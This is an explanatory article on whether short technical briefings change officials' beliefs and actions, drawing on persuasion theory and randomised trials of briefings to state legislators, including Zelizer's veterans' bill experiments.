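# Do short technical briefings change what officials believe and do?

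## What counts as a short briefing, and how its effect is measured

A briefing is a short, planned presentation of technical information to an official, either spoken or written. The official may be a legislator, a mayor or minister, a judge, a civil servant, or a staff member acting for one of them. Scientists, advocacy groups, companies and government employees give briefings. These range from a single page that takes a few minutes to read to a course lasting several weeks. Many concern technical risks, which are possible harms that nobody can judge without specialist knowledge, such as an epidemic, climate change or advanced AI.

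Officials have to decide on such risks whether or not they have that knowledge, and most have little help. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez) says UK parliamentarians' teams often have no more than two to five people. In an analysis cited in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), over half of US state legislators valued research highly, but fewer than a quarter reported access to high-quality research. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) recounts that in 1971 the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his public service, after a member introduced the resolution as a prank. Zelizer does not blame individual legislators for such lapses. Modern policy is too complex for any one person to master, which is why legislatures have committees, research bureaus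 and staff.

Outside organisations also spend substantial sums trying to fill the gap. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings on AI between UK ministers and the industry or its supporters over five quarters. It is easier to count meetings than to establish whether officials understand, believe or do anything different afterwards.

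### The forms a briefing takes

The cheapest form is the emailed fact sheet. Scott and colleagues sent state legislators on health committees one or two emails a week for about a year, up to 75 in all. Each email went out under a researcher's name, linked to a plain-language research summary of a page or two, and offered to answer questions. A mailing like this can reach thousands of offices, and the trial covered 3,034, but it competes with everything else in the inbox. Each mailing in the trial led, on average, to two substantive exchanges, such as a request to meet.

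One-to-one meetings cost far more per official but make it more certain that the official received the material. Zelizer, working as an intern for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus, met legislators one at a time and briefed each on four bills, using a printed sheet that set out the current law, the problem, the proposed fix and the cost. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested a more elaborate version with the US Congress. Their staff asked each office what it needed to know, matched it with suitable researchers and ran the meetings between them. They hoped that offices would keep calling and that the briefings would lead to working relationships.

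A group session reaches many officials at once. In *How Research Affects Policy*, for example, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) held 45-minute talks for Brazilian mayors at a convention. Courses that last several days or weeks can cover methods as well as findings, but they take much more of an official's time.

### The chain from invitation to result

A briefing can fail at any of several steps between the decision to brief someone and a change in the world.

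| Link | What has to happen | How a researcher can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The offer reaches the official | Mailing and call records |
| Attendance | The official turns up, or opens the document | Sign-in sheets, clicks |
| Comprehension | The official can restate the content correctly | A test or an interview |
| Belief | The official thinks the content true | Surveys before and after |
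| Public position | The official goes on record | Speeches, posts, signatures, cosponsorship of bills |
| Official act | The official votes, spends, regulates or drafts | Votes, bill texts, programme records |
| Result | The harm becomes less likely or less severe | Outcome data, often years later |

If a fifth of the remaining cases drop out at each of the six steps from invitation to result, only about a quarter reach the end.

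*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) used a similar ladder to ask 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities what had become of their last five years of work. Of these, 868 had passed results to practitioners, 800 thought the practitioners had read and understood them, and 630 had seen their work cited in reports or plans. Fewer reported efforts to adopt the results (534), influence on decisions (460) or practical application (412). These figures probably overstate the researchers' success, because they rated their own work and passed a step if they answered "sometimes". Even so, the largest drop came at the start, as 361 had seldom or never passed their results on.

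The same survey gives a reason not to assume that success at one step means success at the next. Researchers' dissemination efforts and contacts with users helped predict whether results reached practitioners, but predicted the later steps much less well. Users' receptiveness predicted every step except the last. A well-organised briefing may therefore attract officials without having much influence on what they do afterwards.

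The reasons for failure also differ at each step. An official may attend to socialize and take in little, or understand the briefing but not believe it. A legislator who believes it may stay quiet because their party takes the opposite position. If a legislator does speak up, the bill may still fail. Of the sixteen veterans' bills in Zelizer's study, only six reached the House floor, and the rest usually failed over money.

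Officials can also adopt a position without understanding the briefing or even attending it. Under cue-taking, a legislator adopts a position because a trusted colleague holds it. García Martínez, who briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI, treats a public stance as "a tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue", but also reports that MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw trusted colleagues doing so. A signature may therefore reflect the colleague's influence more than the briefing's content.

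Most studies observe only one or two links in the chain from briefing to outcome and infer the rest. Scott and colleagues counted research language in legislators' social media posts. Crowley and colleagues surveyed congressional staff about the value of research and coded the text of bills. Comprehension gets less attention than it deserves, perhaps because it is awkward to test. Zelizer found legislators more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know. Final outcomes are also hard to observe. Hjort and colleagues tracked whether mayors' municipalities had a policy of sending tax reminder letters, but could not observe whether more people paid their taxes.

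### Instrumental, conceptual and tactical use

Officials can also use the same information for different purposes, which Crowley and colleagues classify using a common typology. In instrumental use, research decides a specific question. In conceptual use, it changes how an official understands a problem without settling a particular decision. In tactical use, an official draws on research to defend or attack a position already held.

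Suppose an engineer briefs a legislature's water committee on the chance that old dams will fail. The committee has money to repair one of two dams and makes instrumental use of the briefing by choosing the one in worse condition, based on the engineer's figures. The chair makes conceptual use of it. She had always thought of dam failures as bad luck with the weather and now sees them as the result of a maintenance backlog. She changes no vote that year, but she asks different questions about later budgets. Another member makes tactical use of it. He has fought one of the reservoirs for a decade and quotes the failure estimate in a speech against it that he would have given anyway.

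The typology owes much to the policy scholar Carol Weiss's 1979 paper "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization". She distinguished seven models of research use, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. Her "problem-solving" model corresponds roughly to instrumental use and her "enlightenment" model to conceptual use. The labels can be confusing because what later writers call tactical use is close to her "political" model, while she used "tactical" for cases where the findings hardly matter, as when an agency points to its research to deflect criticism.

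Weiss doubted that instrumental use was common, because it needs a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and offend no strong political interest. A briefing can make findings clearer and more timely, but it cannot create a decision for officials to make, and it has little influence over political interests. Weiss thought that when single studies did affect decisions directly, the decisions were usually low-level and narrow. In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway draws a similar lesson from an earlier Weiss article, published in 1977, that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to solve it.

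If Weiss was right, a study that looks only at votes will miss much of what briefings do. In the dam example, it would detect the repair but miss the effect on the chair, and a study of speeches might wrongly attribute the opponent's speech to the engineer's briefing. But Landry and colleagues repeat an older criticism that conceptual use can become a catch-all category. An organisation whose briefings changed no decision can always say that they changed how people think about the issue. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a survey of beliefs with a comparison group. A change in thinking is also not necessarily an improvement, since Weiss warned that invalid generalisations spread among officials along with sound ones.

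### Everyone invited, and those who came

Comparing officials who had a briefing with officials who did not is usually a poor way to measure its effect, because briefings are not given out at random. Zelizer points out that party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know. Officials also choose which invitations to accept. As a result, the officials who accept a briefing already differ from those who do not, which distorts the comparison. This problem is called selection.

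Randomisation deals with this. If researchers invite 1,000 of 2,000 officials, chosen at random, to a session on some policy, the invited and uninvited groups will be alike on average in party, schooling and curiosity, and in ways nobody measured. Both groups will also live through the same news, so a shift in opinion caused by events won't be mistaken for an effect of the invitation. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the invitation caused the difference.

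Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 invited officials attend, and that attendance raises adoption of the policy by 10 percentage points among them. That makes 40 extra adoptions. Spread over all 1,000 invitations, the effect is 4 points. The full arithmetic, with invented adoption rates, looks like this:

| Officials | Number | Adopt without an invitation | Adopt with an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
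| Those who attend if invited | 400 | 180 (45%) | 220 (55%) |
| Those who stay away | 600 | 120 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 340 (34%) |

The 4-point gap in the bottom row is the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between everyone assigned to the briefing and everyone not assigned, whether or not they attended. To estimate the effect on attenders, the researcher divides that gap by the share who came, which gives 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points. Ignoring the lottery and comparing attenders with absentees would give 55 − 20 = 35 points, but 25 of those points reflect a difference between the two groups that existed before the briefing.

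The division assumes that the invitation changes nothing for people who stay away. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, calls this the exclusion restriction. If the organiser emails the slides to the absentees and some of them act on what they read, the calculation wrongly counts the effect of the slides as an effect of the session. Some uninvited officials may also attend. The researcher then divides by the difference in attendance between the groups, so if 90% of the invited and 10% of the uninvited attend, the divisor is 0.80. The standard estimate is also biased when officials attend only part of a course, such as two sessions out of three, because they cannot be classed as simply present or absent.

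Dividing increases the estimate and its margin of error in roughly the same proportion, so the result is no more certain. The estimate also applies only to officials who attended because of that particular invitation. A telephone call from a colleague might bring in different people than a mass email would, and the session might work better or worse on them.

The invented figures are close to those from the Brazilian trial, where 37.9% of invited mayors attended and attendance raised adoption by about 10 points. Younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend. The intention-to-treat effect, here about 4 points, is the relevant figure for an organisation deciding whether to pay for another round of invitations, while the effect on attenders is more useful for judging the talk itself. The two effects are nearly equal when almost everyone accepts, as in Zelizer's study, where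 all 76 legislators he approached agreed to meet.

### What a sign-up rate can hide

Campaigns rarely draw lots. They more often report how many officials signed a statement after a meeting, and a high rate sounds like persuasion.

Suppose a group writes to 600 legislators about a technical risk, and only the 100 who already worry about it accept a meeting. Half of those 100 would sign any reasonable statement on the subject, and the other half never sign statements. After 100 meetings the group has 50 signatures, a sign-up rate of 50%, but it hasn't changed anyone's mind and could have collected the same signatures by email.

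The meetings in this story may still have been useful, since a public list of 50 names can give other legislators courage. But we can't tell from the signing rate whether the meetings persuaded legislators or only found those who already agreed. To find out, the group could randomly split the legislators who agree to meet, brief one half before asking for a signature, and send the other half only the statement. If both halves sign at the same rate, the briefing didn't make legislators more likely to sign.

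The problem affects ControlAI's sign-up rate. According to lgonza, roughly 48.5% of the UK parliamentarians the group met went on to sign its statement. That figure excludes politicians who had already declared their support for the cause, but not sympathisers whom nobody had yet asked.

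## What theories of persuasion predict

A briefing can change what an official believes without changing what they do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how this can happen even when the official reasons perfectly well.

### Belief and the threshold for action

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a disaster is coming, and a briefing supplies evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. In 1,000 situations that look the same to the official before the briefing, the danger is real in 20 and absent in 980. If the evidence appears in half of the dangerous situations, it appears in a tenth of the safe ones, which makes 10 dangerous situations and 98 safe ones. An official who has seen the evidence is in one of those 108 situations, so the chance of disaster is now 10 ÷ 108, or about 9%.

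Whether a 9% probability justifies prevention depends on what the disaster and its prevention would cost. Suppose the disaster would cost 100 and preventing it would cost 15. The expected loss from doing nothing is the probability times 100, so prevention is worthwhile only if the probability is above 15%. At 9%, doing nothing is still the sensible decision, even though the official's estimate has more than quadrupled.

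After the same briefing, an official who began at 5% would end at about 21% and act. This evidence changes the decisions of officials who began between roughly 3.4% and 15%. It is too weak for those who began lower, and those who began higher would have acted anyway. The official who began at 2% would need evidence nearly nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, or a second, independent finding as strong as the first, which would raise the estimate to about 34%. A second group citing the same study would add nothing. Asking for less might also work, since an equally effective measure that cost 8 would already be worth taking at 9%.

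An adviser who never lies can still exploit the threshold by choosing what evidence to look for. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor must report the full outcome of an investigation but decides which tests to run and whom to subpoena. The judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without informative evidence the judge always acquits. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all 30 of them along with 30 innocent people. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasoning correctly. An organisation that commissions research before a briefing is in a similar position to the prosecutor.

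These calculations assume that officials weigh unwelcome evidence fairly, but people engaged in motivated reasoning judge it by whether it suits what they already believe or want. The calculations also assume that officials know how strong the evidence is, when officials dealing with a technical risk often have to rely entirely on what the adviser tells them about its strength.

### Advice that the official cannot check

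Economists call advice "cheap talk" when the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can convey this way when the two want somewhat different things, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the simplest case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course.

Let the severity of a risk be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the number and the official doesn't. The official chooses how strictly to regulate, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the severity. The adviser wants the strictness to exceed the severity by a fixed amount *b*, the adviser's bias. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the strictness they wanted and the strictness the official chose.

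Under these conditions, an adviser's exact figures are not credible. If the official took every figure at face value, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to the truth. An official who knew this would subtract 0.1, which would give the adviser a reason to add more. Vaguer statements can be credible, as long as the adviser never gains by choosing a false one.

Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", and the dividing line is at *c*. On hearing "low", the official knows that the severity is between 0 and *c* and does best to choose the midpoint, *c*/2. On hearing "high", the official chooses (*c* + 1)/2. An adviser who finds that the severity is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two words, because otherwise an adviser slightly to one side of the line would do better by switching. That adviser's preferred level is *c* + *b*, so *c* + *b* must lie halfway between the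 official's two choices:

*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (*c* + 1)/2] = *c*/2 + ¼

*c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3. The official then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser who finds a severity of 0.3 would like the official to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices.

With more than two messages, the same condition applies at every dividing line and makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If *b* = 0.1, three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale has length 1, so at most two messages can be credible. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the upper of two intervals would have to be longer than the lower by the whole length of the scale, so even two messages are not credible and the official has no reason to listen.

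| Adviser's bias | Most messages that can be credible | Dividing lines | Share of the official's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None | 100% |

The last column measures uncertainty by the average squared error of the official's choice. Two crude words, "low" and "high", remove almost two-thirds of it. "Low" narrows the severity to an interval of width 0.3, while "high" leaves one of 0.7. A campaigner known to favour strict regulation is therefore more informative when reassuring officials than when alarming them, and cannot credibly distinguish a serious risk from a catastrophic one. The campaigner loses by this too, since with squared losses both sides do better when more information gets through. These figures are upper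 limits, because every model of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing useful and the official ignores the advice.

Credible advice does not make regulation stricter on average, either. With *b* = 0.1, the official chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten. The average is 0.5, the same level the official would have chosen without advice. A trial that measured only average support for regulation could therefore miss a briefing's effect even if officials had learned a great deal from it.

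Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, applied the model to legislatures. A committee can put resources into finding out what a policy would do before it proposes a bill to the full chamber, which cannot see what the committee learned. In their example, an agriculture committee wants farm incomes to rise by more than the chamber does, so it has a reason to understate what farmers will earn without subsidies. The chamber can therefore infer little from a proposal for large subsidies, but more from a proposal for small ones. If the two bodies' goals are too far apart, the chamber learns nothing from the committee's proposals, and the committee has no reason to study the question. Gilligan and Krehbiel use this to explain why a chamber sometimes gives up its right to amend a committee's bills. A take-it-or-leave-it vote gives the committee more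 influence, and therefore a reason to become expert. An outside organisation that briefs officials can't count on a similar concession.

It can, however, make its advice easier to trust. Bias matters less if officials can check the claims. If two advisers both know the truth, an official can discourage lying by consulting both and answering any disagreement with a choice that neither would like, if such a choice exists. Comparisons can also be credible when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one. Nobody would believe the seller's praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a group that wanted action on either of two risks, and didn't mind which, could credibly tell officials which was worse.

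On highly technical subjects, officials may instead defer too much to a biased adviser. The official in Crawford and Sobel's model can correct for bias because the problem has only one unknown number. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, studied a setting with many possible actions and many unknowns, and found an equilibrium in which the expert gets the outcome she would have chosen with full authority. Intuitively, an official who learns what one policy would do may learn little about the alternatives, and so cannot safely adjust the recommendation.

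### Help for those who already agree

Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they would spend their time on undecided legislators. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, trace this puzzle back to a 1963 study of American trade policy and argue that lobbyists are trying to help their allies get more done, not to change anyone's mind.

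The argument starts from the premise that legislators care about more issues than their offices have time to influence. A lobbyist works on only a few issues and can supply analysis, information about how colleagues will vote, and labour such as drafting a speech. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator from an older study who said that lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours to learn by reading.

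Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours a week and spends a tenth of them on dam safety. A briefing saves it four hours of research. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same way, it spends only 24 minutes of the saved time on dam safety and the rest on other issues. A colleague whose office already spends half its time on dam safety would spend two of the four hours on it. The lobbyist therefore gets the most from helping the strongest ally. Hall and Deardorff think that in practice lobbying works more like a matching grant. The lobbyist offers to develop an amendment if the legislator's staff will work on it too, which makes the issue a better use of the office's time than before.

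On this account, a briefing seldom changes a legislator's position. Opponents have no use for the material, and undecided legislators may waste it. Hall and Deardorff think direct persuasion can work when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and its outcome is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom coincide. Even then, lobbyists may do better by equipping an ally to win over the undecided colleague. Comparing the votes of lobbied and unlobbied legislators would miss that influence, along with any work that never leads to a vote. Hall and Miler extended the model to legislators' oversight of government agencies, where intervening takes substantial resources and legislators have little incentive to do it.

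Selection could also explain why lobbyists mostly see their allies, since allies may be the ones who agree to meet. Hall and Deardorff's best reply is that lobbyists are experienced, well paid and expected to win, so they would probably have noticed if converting people worked better. This argument is reasonable for trade policy or farm bills, but weaker for a new technical risk, where most officials have no settled position and there are few allies to help. The basic model also treats preferences as fixed, so it can't explain how someone becomes an ally.

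### Too much to read

Hall and Deardorff remark in a footnote that legislators lack the capacity to use information more than they lack information, a point others have made central to their accounts. Zelizer cites Jones and Baumgartner (2005), among others, for the view that legislators are overwhelmed with information and don't know which of it to trust. His example is Senator Jon Tester, who complained in 2017 of receiving a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote.

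If officials are short of attention, a briefing matters mainly because it gets them to think about a subject that week. Bayes' rule describes how beliefs change once officials take in the evidence, but many never do. If ten officials start at 2% and only one reads the briefing closely enough to reach 9%, while the other nine stay at 2%, the average belief rises to just 2.7%.

This account also implies that a briefing can work without telling officials anything new. Reminding a busy minister of a forgotten report may be enough, even though a perfect Bayesian with a perfect memory would ignore the reminder. Timing should matter a great deal, because officials will pay more attention to a briefing on dam failure the week after a flood. The effect should also fade as other subjects compete for their attention. The weakness of the account is that it can explain almost any result afterwards, since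 a failed briefing can always be explained by saying that something else caught the official's attention. To test the account, researchers need to vary the timing or repetition of a briefing while keeping its content the same.

### Where the theories disagree

The four accounts can all be partly right, and one official may fit different accounts at different times. But they imply different results in a well-designed trial.

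| Account | Whose behaviour changes | Does the source matter? | Can belief move without action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Officials just below their threshold for acting | Only as a guide to how strong the evidence is | Yes, whenever the new estimate stops short of the threshold |
| Cheap talk | Officials whose goals are close to the adviser's | Yes, a neutral source conveys more than a biased one | Only when the choice is all-or-nothing |
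| Legislative subsidy | Existing allies, especially the most committed | Yes, the source must share the official's goal and offer usable help | The reverse is typical: more action with no change of belief |
| Attention | Officials with room on their agenda at the time | Mainly in getting noticed | Yes, if the official agrees and then turns to something else |

The source of a briefing is the easiest feature for researchers to vary. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had a legislative staffer and an outside advocate provide the same information. If the staffer has more effect, that favours cheap talk over an account in which only the content matters. It would be weaker evidence against legislative subsidy, because an advocate's help may affect how much work an office does, which a count of supporters would miss. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may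 matter most while legislators are still drafting a bill or amending it in committee. To test for a subsidy, a researcher would have to record who was an ally before the briefing and then measure how much work each office did on the issue.

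## Randomised trials of face-to-face briefings for legislators

To test a briefing properly, a researcher needs a legislature that will allow them to randomly assign which members are briefed on which bills. Zelizer gained this access by offering to work for free. As a doctoral student, he asked the House speaker's staff in a southern US state whether he could start a caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he recalls suggesting veterans' affairs or mental health because he didn't want to start a partisan fight. A Veterans Caucus already existed, and in 2015 it took him on as an unpaid intern and let him run his trial.

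### One-to-one briefings on veterans' bills

The trial covered 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' bills of that session, and 76 of the 99 House members. For each legislator, Zelizer drew the four bills at random and went through them in about 15 minutes. This gave 1,216 pairs of one legislator and one bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Every legislator heard about some bills and not others, so a member who signs almost everything could not distort the comparison. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out what other politicians and interest groups thought of them. He did not tell legislators that he would later check which bills they had cosponsored.

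One of the bills concerned students training to be military officers. The state stopped paying a college scholarship once a student passed a set number of credit hours, and officer-training courses counted towards the limit, so these students could lose up to two semesters of support. The bill would have exempted the courses, at a cost of at least $200,000 a year. The bill is easy to like once explained, but it failed, probably because of the cost.

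Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5% of those on which they had one. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that a briefing added 5.0 percentage points, an increase of about 60% over the rate without a briefing. The standard error (a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance) was 1.7 points. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, here between 1.6 and 8.4 points. The briefings produced about 15 extra signatures, or one for every five meetings.

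One bill had a serious drafting error that provoked opposition from powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefings on the bill were critical. Based on his percentages, 13 of the 21 legislators he briefed on it became cosponsors, compared with 43 of the 55 he did not brief. In the House vote, 16 of the 21 supported it, compared with 51 of the 55. The numbers are small, and Zelizer acknowledges that he singled out this bill after the fact. But the result is hard to explain if briefings only bring a bill to legislators' attention, since that should have increased support.

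The timing of the vote makes the result less reassuring. By then, the sponsor had corrected the error and was asking for cosponsors during the floor debate. Some briefed legislators therefore seem to have withheld support from the bill because of a fault it no longer had. Anyone who briefs officials on a fast-moving subject runs the same risk, and a follow-up message would have been an easy precaution.

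The flawed bill also attracted 56 of the 115 signatures in the trial. Excluding that bill, legislators cosponsored about 4% of the bills they were not briefed on and 10% of those they were. A briefing therefore more than doubled support for an ordinary veterans' bill, but from a very low rate.

Zelizer also tested whether the effect depended on how close a legislator was to the bill's sponsor, measured by the share of the sponsor's other bills that the legislator had signed. Briefings made little difference to legislators who rarely signed the sponsor's bills. They raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% at the average level of closeness, and by more among closer colleagues. Both the cheap-talk and the legislative-subsidy accounts predict this pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The pattern is also less certain than the average effect. When Zelizer measured closeness using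 the previous session's signatures, which his briefings could not have influenced, it was about half as strong and could have arisen by chance.

Zelizer argues that the briefings did more than remind legislators that the bills existed. He compares bills that reached the House floor with bills that died in committee. Everyone should have heard of the bills that reached the floor, so a reminder should have mattered less for them, yet the briefing effect was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the others. This is evidence against the simplest version of the reminder explanation, but only six bills reached the floor, and a legislator can know that a bill exists without having thought about it. The trial gives good evidence that briefings changed legislators' public positions, but only indirect evidence that legislators learned anything, because Zelizer did not test what they remembered. It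 also gives little evidence about votes, since the flawed bill was the only one that anyone voted against.

### Spillover between office-mates

Most members of this House shared a suite with one or two colleagues, and their assistants sat together in a front room. Zelizer had a desk in one of these rooms and suspected that information passed between office-mates there. In 2016 he repeated the trial with 81 legislators and 16 bills. This time he never briefed two office-mates on the same bill, so that he could see whether briefing one would change what the other did. He then pooled the results from both years for legislators in shared offices.

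| Who received a briefing on the bill | Share who cosponsored | Adjusted effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither office-mate | 10.4% | | |
| Only the legislator's office-mate | 19.1% | +3.5 points | 1.6 |
| Only the legislator | 20.8% | +4.5 points | 1.9 |
| Both | 19.7% | +11.8 points | 2.9 |

After adjustment, an office-mate's briefing had 79% of the effect of the legislator's own. For every ten legislators who cosponsored because of their own briefing, about eight more did so because an office-mate was briefed. The adjustment matters a great deal because legislators cosponsored more in 2016 than in 2015, and some unusually popular bills by chance came up more often in the 2016 briefings. All the cases where both office-mates had a briefing come from 2015, so their raw rate of 19.7% is a much larger increase than it seems.

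The effect on office-mates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that failed in committee. Zelizer concludes that legislators seek a colleague's view when they will soon have to vote. The timing of the signatures supports this conclusion. According to *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019), he delivered his reports between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen weeks. The legislators he briefed began to sign in greater numbers around week eight or nine, but their office-mates did so only from about week ten or even twelve.

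The pooled figure of 79% combines two years with very different results, which *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer, 2018) reports separately. In 2015, an office-mate's briefing had no effect on its own (0.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9). In 2016 it had an effect of 6.4 points, more than the 4.4 points from a legislator's own briefing. In his 2022 interview, Zelizer put the figure at about 60% rather than 79%. Some spillover probably took place, but the trials don't measure its size precisely. They also don't show that sharing an office caused it, because legislators chose their office-mates and tended to choose friends from the same party and similar districts.

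Spillover makes it harder to measure a briefing's effect by comparing briefed and unbriefed colleagues. Suppose 200 legislators share 100 two-person offices, and 10% of them would cosponsor a bill even if no one were briefed. A campaign briefs one legislator in each office, which produces 5 extra cosponsors among those briefed and 4 among their office-mates. As a result, 15 briefed and 14 unbriefed legislators cosponsor the bill. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 1 percentage point, even though the campaign gained 9 cosponsors.

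A better comparison group would be legislators in offices where nobody heard the briefing, the group Zelizer used for his pooled estimates. His simpler comparison for 2015 was also fairly safe because he had drawn bills separately for each legislator. Briefed and unbriefed legislators were therefore about equally likely to have a briefed office-mate, and most of the spillover cancelled out. That comparison still would not have counted the signatures that the office-mates added.

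A comparison can also overstate a briefing's effect if legislators are willing to sign only a few bills, because the briefing may gain a signature for one bill at the expense of another. Zelizer checked this among the 19 legislators who had offices to themselves in 2016. Those who had no briefings cosponsored 15% of the bills, while those who had briefings cosponsored 11% of the bills their briefings didn't cover. With so few legislators, the difference could easily be due to chance. A separate bill-by-bill check also found no clear sign that briefings took signatures from other bills.

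Evidence from other legislatures is mixed. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, a 2008 trial, Butler and Nickerson polled 10,690 New Mexicans on the governor's spending proposals and sent district results to a random half of the state's legislators. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with opinion in their districts. Coppock later searched the same data for spillover between legislators with similar ideologies. After correcting an error in his first analysis, he concluded that the trial was too small to detect it. Once he allowed for spillover, the direct effect was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

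Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied whether members of Congress who joined a committee partway through a session influenced how colleagues who usually cosponsored their bills voted on the committee's subjects. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said that these colleagues voted with the new committee member about four more times over a session, although they already agreed on 73% of votes. Committee assignments were not random, but the result suggests that an expert colleague can influence votes even in a highly partisan legislature.

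### Discussion in a caucus

Zelizer also ran two trials in which legislators briefed one another. In the first, 16 first-term members of a bipartisan caucus proposed 45 bills that they were willing to present, and he randomly selected one from each member. Only nine members came to the meetings, which left 25 bills in the study. Zelizer announced the selections only after each meeting had begun, so nobody could have stayed away because of them. The sponsors explained what their bills would do and answered questions about costs and existing law. Some also made personal appeals. The sponsor of a bill to supply first responders with a drug that reverses opioid overdoses spoke of a brother-in-law who had died of one.

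In the first trial, members who attended the meetings cosponsored 38% of the selected bills from the other party, compared with 10% of the bills Zelizer had not selected. The two trials combined show a much smaller effect. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, re-analysed the data and reproduced Zelizer's estimates of 2.0 points among all legislators (standard error 1.6) and 4.9 points among those who attended (standard error 3.0). The effect on attenders was similar whether or not they belonged to the sponsor's party. PoliSciData's *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* describes this as roughly twice the usual support among caucus members.

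The re-analysis used 6,633 legislator–bill pairs, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Zelizer assigned whole bills to discussion, so if a popular bill happened to be chosen, dozens of legislators would seem to have responded to the discussion. When Lee-Whiting and colleagues allowed for this, only three of their nine comparisons were statistically significant.

Zelizer found no clear effect of discussion on whether bills passed or were amended, but he had too few bills to rule one out. In the first trial, he estimated that discussion lowered a bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 18, so the true effect could have been a large increase or a large decrease.

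### The same information from a staffer and an advocate

For the 2016 trial, Camp and colleagues also recruited a second messenger, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and now advocated for veterans' causes there. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and the caucus staffer met 25 of 29, both giving the same information in person. Camp and colleagues then added three trials in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent information in writing and asked legislators to tweet their support for education funding.

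| Trial | Source and method | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Caucus staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 points (3.1) |
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| North, 2016 | College lobbyist, two emails | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| North, 2017 | Same lobbyist, email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
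| North, 2018 | Trade association president, email | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. The raw figures overstate the case for this because two bills that legislators were likely to support anyway came up more often than they should have in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this reduced the staffer's effect from over 10 points to 4.0. With a standard error of 3.1, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points, so this trial alone does not establish that the staffer had any effect. The estimate is more believable because it is close to the 5.0 points from 2015. The adjusted gap between the staffer and the advocate, 5.2 points, could also be due to chance.

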